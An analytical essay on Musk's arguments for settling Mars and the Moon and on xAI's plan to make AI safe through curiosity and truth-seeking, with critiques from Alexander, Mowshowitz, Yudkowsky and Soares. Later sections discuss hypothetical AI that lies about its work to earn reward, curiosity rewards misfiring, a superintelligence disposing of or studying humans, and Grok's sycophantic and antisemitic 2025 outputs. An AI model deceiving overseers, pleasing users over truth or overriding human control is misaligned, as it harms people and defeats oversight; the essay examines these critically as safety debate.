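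These are real advances towards a fully reusable rocket, which any affordable settlement would need. But a Starship must also refuel in orbit before it can travel far from Earth, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* noted in February that SpaceX had repeatedly delayed its demonstration of this. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, quotes an assessment from October that Starship "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can carry out full missions to the Moon or Mars.

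Musk's target dates for landing on Mars have slipped for a decade. In 2016 he proposed landing a Dragon capsule there by 2018, and a year later he suggested that Starship could land in 2022, according to Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*. In May 2025 he gave "50-50" odds of launching Starships to Mars in late 2026 with Tesla's Optimus robots aboard, The Space Review reported. In December 2026 he told the podcaster Tim Pool that he hoped for an uncrewed landing in five to six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

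By then Musk had also changed the destination. In January 2025 he had called the Moon "a distraction", but on 8 February 2026 he announced in a post that SpaceX had shifted its focus to "a self-growing city on the Moon". He thought this might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for a city on Mars. By that estimate, he will be at least in his mid-seventies before a Mars city makes his share award possible. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* quotes the post, in which he wrote that the mission "remains the same".

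Musk put the Moon first because he expected faster learning there. In a post reported in NDTV's *Moon Before Mars*, he explained that ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months but for the Moon every 10 days. That would give about 79 chances to send a corrected part to the Moon for every chance to send one to Mars. Politics also favored the Moon. A White House order of December 2025 called for a crewed Moon landing by 2028 and the start of an outpost by 2030, and The Space Review noted that SpaceX was already under pressure to speed up the lunar lander it is building for NASA.

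The Moon dates have begun to slip too. In February SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed landing in March 2027. By December Musk hoped for one in 2028, with a fair chance of landing people by the end of that year, according to IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026). In July he spoke of taking "tens of thousands" of people to a Moon base within ten years, a number he admitted was rather outrageous, according to Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026).

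The Moon makes good sense as a training ground, but it is a worse backup than Mars. It is three days from Earth, so a war or an epidemic could spread there much more easily, and it has very little of the carbon and nitrogen that settlers need to grow food.

### Could a colony outlive Earth?

A colony that depends on supplies from Earth is not a backup. In the illustration, every catastrophe on Earth would then also kill the settlers, and the chance of losing everyone would return to at least 10%.

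Musk accepts this. He measures progress by the time left until there is "a self-sustaining civilization on Mars", according to a May 2025 talk quoted in *Musk says SpaceX focus is on the moon rather than Mars*. His usual test is whether the city would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming. In the same talk he described sending 1,000 to 2,000 ships in each launch window. If each carried 100 people, a capacity he has often mentioned, moving a million people would take between 11 and 22 years, not counting cargo ships.

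Nobody knows whether a million people would be enough to make a colony self-sufficient. Taiwan has 23 million and makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, but it relies on machines from the Netherlands. Settlers on Mars would need industry even to have air to breathe. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who has campaigned for Mars settlement since the 1990s, argues that they could use local resources, for instance by making rocket fuel from the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They could also make do with older technology, and robots might do the work of many people. Self-sufficiency is therefore conceivable but still distant, and nearly all the cost of the colony would come before it offered any protection.

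### Mars or a shelter at home

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former Astronomer Royal, wrote in *On the Future* (2018) that it is "a dangerous delusion" to think that space offers an escape from Earth's problems. He thinks dealing with climate change is easy compared with making Mars habitable. Musk can fairly answer that he isn't proposing an escape. He has warned that early settlers will work hard in cramped conditions and that some will probably die. His argument requires only that enough people live elsewhere to carry on. Rees would cheer on privately funded adventurers who went.

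Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, raises an objection that is harder to answer. He argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Earth was a better place to live just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs than Mars is now. Some mammals survived the impact, but none could survive unprotected on Mars. The equipment that would keep people alive on Mars would therefore work more easily, and surely more cheaply, in shelters on a ruined Earth, which would still have air, water and normal gravity.

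Defenders of Mars can reply that people have little reason to maintain a bunker for centuries, while the inhabitants of a city depend on its machines every day. A million people could also preserve far more knowledge and industry than a few hundred in a bunker, and could eventually resettle Earth. Distance matters too, because an engineered disease or an enemy army could reach a shelter on Earth.

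So Mars has an advantage only in disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, including people in shelters, but spare Mars. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Nick Beckstead examined purpose-built refuges and thought they would determine whether humanity survived in few scenarios, partly because submarines, existing bunkers and isolated peoples already give humanity some chance of recovery. His doubts also apply to Mars. Shelters are a better use of money for the coming decades, when no colony could survive without Earth. Over many centuries, the case for Mars looks stronger, because a rare disaster is more likely to occur in that time and a city could grow large enough to support itself.

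### Biology and law

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began researching *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts and became sceptical. A colony that can't raise children will last one generation, and nobody knows whether people can conceive, carry and raise healthy children in Martian gravity, which is a little over a third of Earth's. Astronauts on space stations have lived in weightlessness, and the Apollo crews spent at most about three days in the Moon's gravity. Settlers would also have to cope with radiation and toxic perchlorate salts in the soil.

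The Weinersmiths also worry about law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any nation to claim territory beyond Earth and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. There are few good sites, so a rush for them could bring nuclear powers into conflict. SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink describe Mars as a "free planet" over which no Earth-based government has authority. That clause has little legal force, because under the treaty a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard.

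The Weinersmiths recommend decades of research, then large-scale settlement once people know how to do it. Musk's answer to such proposals is that the window for settling Mars might close during the research. But much of that research, such as breeding animals in reduced gravity, would have to come early in his plan too, and a Moon base would be a good place to start it. The disagreement is about whether to commit to a city before the results are known.

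### Survival at any cost

Rebecca Charbonneau objects that survivalist thinking justifies escalation whatever the consequences. Her objection is more about the form of Musk's argument than about the engineering. If all the consciousness in the galaxy is at stake, even a tiny reduction in danger can seem to justify any ordinary sacrifice, and the argument sets no limit on how much to sacrifice.

In a 2021 Netflix documentary about Inspiration4, a private spaceflight, Musk said that more than 99% of the economy should go towards problems on Earth and perhaps 1% or less towards extending life beyond it. Even 1% of the world economy is more than $1 trillion a year, over 300 times what SpaceX spent developing Starship in 2025. A 1% limit also fits poorly with his call at Davos to do "everything possible".

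But a budget doesn't limit the dangers that new technology creates. In 1994 Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and people able to settle Mars would probably have that technology. In the illustration, a second planet lowers the chance of losing everyone from 10% to about 5%. If the technology developed along the way added five percentage points to the risk of a single disaster killing everyone on both planets, it would cancel that gain.

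## From preserving consciousness to "understand the universe"

Musk wants consciousness to expand as well as survive. His reasons come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and in 2023 he built them into xAI's mission and into a plan for making AI safe.

### Finding the question

In Douglas Adams's novel, a computer called Deep Thought spends seven and a half million years answering the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and produces the answer 42. The answer is useless because nobody knows what the question was. Deep Thought therefore designs Earth, a greater computer made partly of living beings, to find the question. A demolition fleet destroys Earth five minutes before it would have finished.

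Musk concludes that asking questions is harder than answering them. In an interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the most important questions are probably those we don't yet know to ask. If so, nobody can tell in advance which kind of mind will think of them, so it makes sense to have many minds of many kinds. This is a good argument for increasing both the scope and the scale of consciousness.

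Musk added connection to his list of more people, more planets and digital minds when he spoke to Kamath. He compared humanity to a body of 30 to 40 trillion cells and suggested that people connected on one platform would understand more.

More people means more consciousness, but a platform that connects people adds no new minds, and a computer adds consciousness only if it has experiences. If the aim is to ask good questions, intelligence might be enough without consciousness. The argument also treats consciousness as valuable for what it can find out, which is an odd reason to care about most conscious beings. Few parents, for example, want their children to survive for the sake of what they might discover.

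### A curious AI as a safety plan

xAI began with a worry about survival. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes a conversation by a pool in Austin that March. Musk asked how to make AI safe and "assure that human consciousness survives". In April he gave his new team three goals: an AI that writes code, a politically neutral chatbot, and eventually a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He thought an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity, as "an interesting part of the universe".

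Musk made the same case in public when he launched xAI in July 2023. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him as saying that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi effect. He said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

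Alexander sympathised with the worry about whose morality to use, but pointed out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal. He thought there was little evidence for the Waluigi effect, and that if it were real, a curious AI could also flip into one that prefers boring rocks to interesting people.

By 2026 the mission had become a plan to build a vast number of solar-powered AI satellites. When Musk announced on 2 February that SpaceX was merging with xAI, he wrote that the companies would build "a sentient sun", meaning the satellites, to understand the universe and would carry "the light of consciousness" to other stars, as Fortune (2026) reported. In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to start launching the satellites as early as 2028.

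Musk explained the plan that February to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He predicted that within five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year, and he compared silicon and biological intelligence by the power they use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 160 gigawatts. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts, so if Musk is right, machines will soon use more power than human brains. But watts measure only electricity, and if the machines feel nothing, building more of them will not increase the amount of consciousness.

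### The argument Musk made to Patel

Musk told Patel that xAI's mission would itself lead an AI to keep humans alive. His reasoning, put in order, was this:

1. A mind can understand the universe only if it exists and is curious.
2. Understanding requires intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe will therefore want intelligence and consciousness to spread, last longer and take more forms.
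4. Such an AI will also be curious about where humanity is going, which it can't find out if humans are gone.
5. It will therefore want humanity to continue and expand.

Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans are three separate goals. He said that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees and had instead set up protected zones for them. That is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered. Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for.

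Musk replied that he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If Grok needs that instruction, the mission to understand the universe isn't enough to make it expand human consciousness. Musk would be adding loyalty to humans as a second value, which is much closer to the programmed morality he had hoped to avoid.

The second step doesn't help humans either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, distinguishes the goal of humans understanding the universe from the goal of some mind understanding it. Only the first requires humans. If understanding requires consciousness, an AI that understands the universe is already conscious and doesn't need ours. If it doesn't, an unconscious AI could complete the mission after every conscious being had died.

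Humanity's survival then depends on curiosity about humans. Mowshowitz thinks even that curiosity could work against us, because the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if it goes nowhere.

### Are humans interesting enough?

Musk's claim that humans are more interesting than rocks is easy to accept. Patel objected that an AI would have options besides humans and rocks. It could turn the matter on Earth into something else that it might find more interesting than us.

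Musk's reply was the best part of his case. He said that eliminating humanity would get the AI only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all identical, and that it would lose the chance to see how humanity might evolve. Figures he gave earlier in the interview support his claim that the gain would be minuscule. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI using the Sun's whole output would give up only that fraction by leaving Earth's sunlight alone.

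Preserving humans would require the AI to give up much more at the start, when all its factories and power stations are on Earth and humans can still switch them off. Even later, when it would have to give up little, humans are protected only if the AI gets something from preserving them that it couldn't get by giving up less. Mowshowitz asks why the extra robots would have to be identical, since an AI that valued variety could make them different.

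Alexander doubts that being interesting to an AI would be good for us anyway. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the other half. It might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and study simulations that use fewer resources, or lose interest once it had learned what flourishing humans do. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly write that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truth.

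A defender of Musk could reply that a simulation is only as good as its match with the original, so a careful scientist would keep the original. Field biologists prize undisturbed habitats for this reason. This argument supports keeping a study population, for which a few thousand people might be enough, but it doesn't justify spreading humanity across the galaxy.

Adams's novel contains a version of Alexander's objection, in which curious beings endanger a man because he interests them. Earth's owners, who look like mice, still want the question after the planet is destroyed. They suspect that part of it is in the brain of Arthur Dent, an Englishman who survived, so they offer to buy his brain and dice it.

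When Patel pressed him on why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk said "these things are only probabilities" and trying was better than not trying. Trying is better than building the same AI with no goal in mind, but Alexander's alternative was an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas nobody could call off an AI that cared only about its curiosity. Musk would say that nobody can give orders to something vastly more intelligent than humans. If he is right, the obvious alternative is not to build it. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, calling for an international ban on superintelligence.

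### Truth and good behaviour

Musk considers truth-seeking essential because a deluded mind would only think it understood the universe. He also believes that forcing an AI to lie could drive it insane. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders both to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and to keep them from knowing about it, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson, that HAL followed its instructions in a way nobody wanted. Arthur C. Clarke's novel partly supports Musk, since it attributes HAL's breakdown to the conflict between truth and concealment, but avoiding that conflict wouldn't guarantee that an AI behaved well.

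Patel objected that physicists had made real discoveries while working for the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, so an AI could also be rigorous about physics and still serve terrible ends. Musk answered that scientists trapped in such a system need not believe in it, and said that the Nazis had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for wanting to go to the Moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo arrested von Braun in 1944 but released him after about two weeks without a trial, and his rockets went on to kill thousands of people. Patel overstated his example by calling Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Heisenberg worked on Germany's nuclear programme but never joined the Nazi party.

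By answering this way, Musk concedes that knowing what is true about the world doesn't settle what to do with that knowledge. Even if von Braun privately disagreed with his superiors, his accurate understanding of rocketry didn't protect the people his rockets hit. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

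An AI could also know the truth and still lie about it. Patel described an AI that designs a rocket engine too complex for humans to check and earns its reward by lying about what it has done. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, because nobody can fool physics. Patel agreed that the engine would have to work, but said the AI could still fool people about what it had done. Musk first replied that humans fool one another all the time. He then said, more usefully, that engineers need something like a debugger for AI that can trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to its origin in training. He said xAI was working on this and praised Anthropic's progress. Such a tool might well make AI safer, but it would be just as useful to a company whose AI had some other mission.

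### What xAI trains for

Alexander doubts that anyone could reliably make an AI curious, even if curiosity were the right goal. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, but many different goals can produce the rewarded behaviour. An AI that explored jungles and icy moons might look curious when its actual goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be much easier if the solar system were empty. Or it might judge how interesting something is by its complexity, and so prefer random noise to people.

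Experiments have produced a small version of that last problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded software agents for encountering things they failed to predict. When they put a television in a maze and let the agent change to random channels, the agent learned to solve the maze far more slowly. Researchers can design curiosity rewards that avoid this problem, but only if they notice it first.

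Grok has also been hard to steer. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that in 2025, after xAI told it not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. It also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually told it not to look up his opinions on controversial subjects. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". By his own account, then, this version of Grok lacked the devotion to truth that would keep an AI from changing its answers to please people.

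SpaceX describes Grok in its prospectus as a "truth-seeking AI model" and defines truth-seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality". It says access to about 350 million posts a day on X helps with this. The posts make Grok's information more recent, but they also include rumours and lies, and in 2023 Musk worried about chatbots flooding the platform with disinformation.

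A search found no xAI document showing that the mission shapes how the company trains its models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI assistant", but this is a statement of intended use. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, briefly describes training on public and internal data, then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning "on human and synthetic reward signals". Those signals could include a reward for honesty or curiosity, but the card doesn't specify what they measure. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI mentions extra training on data from the programming tool Cursor to improve coding.

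That matches how the company sells the product. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, while the company was pitching it mainly as a tool for coding and other work. Training a model to write good code does not test whether curiosity would make a superintelligence spare humanity.

### Whose consciousness?

Musk fell out with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, over whether a conscious machine would be as good as a human. According to Isaacson, Musk argued at his own 2013 birthday party that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter if machines could be conscious too. In Isaacson's paraphrase, Musk replied that human consciousness was "a precious flicker of light in the universe". Page called him a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk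 answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." If the paraphrase is faithful, Musk was using the image of a light ten years before the Rome speech.

Musk told the story again under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded and later left. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated the exchange to 2015 and gives the insult as "specieist". Musk and Page argued about AI many times, so there may have been more than one such quarrel. Neither Isaacson nor Roytburg includes a comment from Page.

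The two versions also attribute different views to Page. In Isaacson's, he values machines that are conscious. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that Page thought the death of all humans would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives", and that Musk had told him this was insane. A person could reasonably hold the first view and reject the second, because if the surviving AI were unconscious, nobody would be left to enjoy or understand anything.

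Two months before that testimony, Musk had sounded rather like Page. Patel asked him why a hostile AI wouldn't follow humans to Mars. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had raised a similar worry in 2012, when Musk told him that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness through a war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis said Musk should add AI to his list of threats. Isaacson writes that Musk thought in silence for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

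This time Musk answered, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said that consciousness was the important thing and that most future intelligence would be AI. He thought it would be good for intelligence to continue, "ideally" including human intelligence and consciousness. When Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was for AI on Mars to carry on the light even if something happened to the humans, Musk said "Yeah", then added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride".

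This deals with AI as a common-cause risk by requiring consciousness to survive, but not necessarily humans. An AI that killed everyone on both planets would still preserve consciousness if it were conscious itself. Musk has some basis for thinking it could be, given his November post putting silicon on a par with carbon, but he admitted to Patel that consciousness is "more of a debatable thing" than intelligence. If he is wrong, the AI could fill the galaxy with machines that experience nothing.

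Musk was already including digital minds in 2021, when he spoke of "silicon consciousness." He may also still prefer humans. He can consistently rank a future with humans and AI above one with conscious AI alone, and rank both above a dead universe. Page's question in 2013 was about the first two of these outcomes, and Patel's was closer to the last two. On this point, the change looks like a large shift in emphasis rather than a reversal.

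Musk has changed his view on human control of AI. In the 2010s, according to Isaacson, he wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's will, which became one of the reasons for his brain-implant company, Neuralink. He now expects human intelligence to fall below 1% of the total and told Patel it would be "foolish to assume" that humans could stay in charge. In court he compared AI to a "very smart child" whom parents can't control once it has grown up but can teach honesty and goodness, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He still described Neuralink to the court as a route to safety through "AI-human symbiosis", so he hasn't entirely abandoned his earlier hope.

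Musk's idea of a good outcome is the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people live in comfort and vastly superior machines run things. Mowshowitz considers that future fairly dystopian because what most of its humans do hardly matters. He concludes that Musk is pro-human in theory but is preparing the way for a future without humans.

Valuing the "scope and scale" of consciousness would give humans little protection. If human minds make up 1% of all consciousness, their extinction reduces its scale by only 1%, and faster production of AI could soon make up the loss. At the million-to-one ratio Musk also mentioned, the loss would be about one part in a million. Only scope, the variety of minds, would protect humans, and a small population would preserve that variety almost as well as a large one.

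In SpaceX's prospectus, Grok's purpose is "to enable humanity to understand the universe", which is a better goal than the one Musk defended to Patel. xAI (2025) similarly wrote in its safety framework that its models should "help us all" to understand it. This goal requires humans to do the understanding, so it fails if they die out or survive only as specimens. The sentient sun described in the merger announcement, by contrast, could understand the universe without humans.
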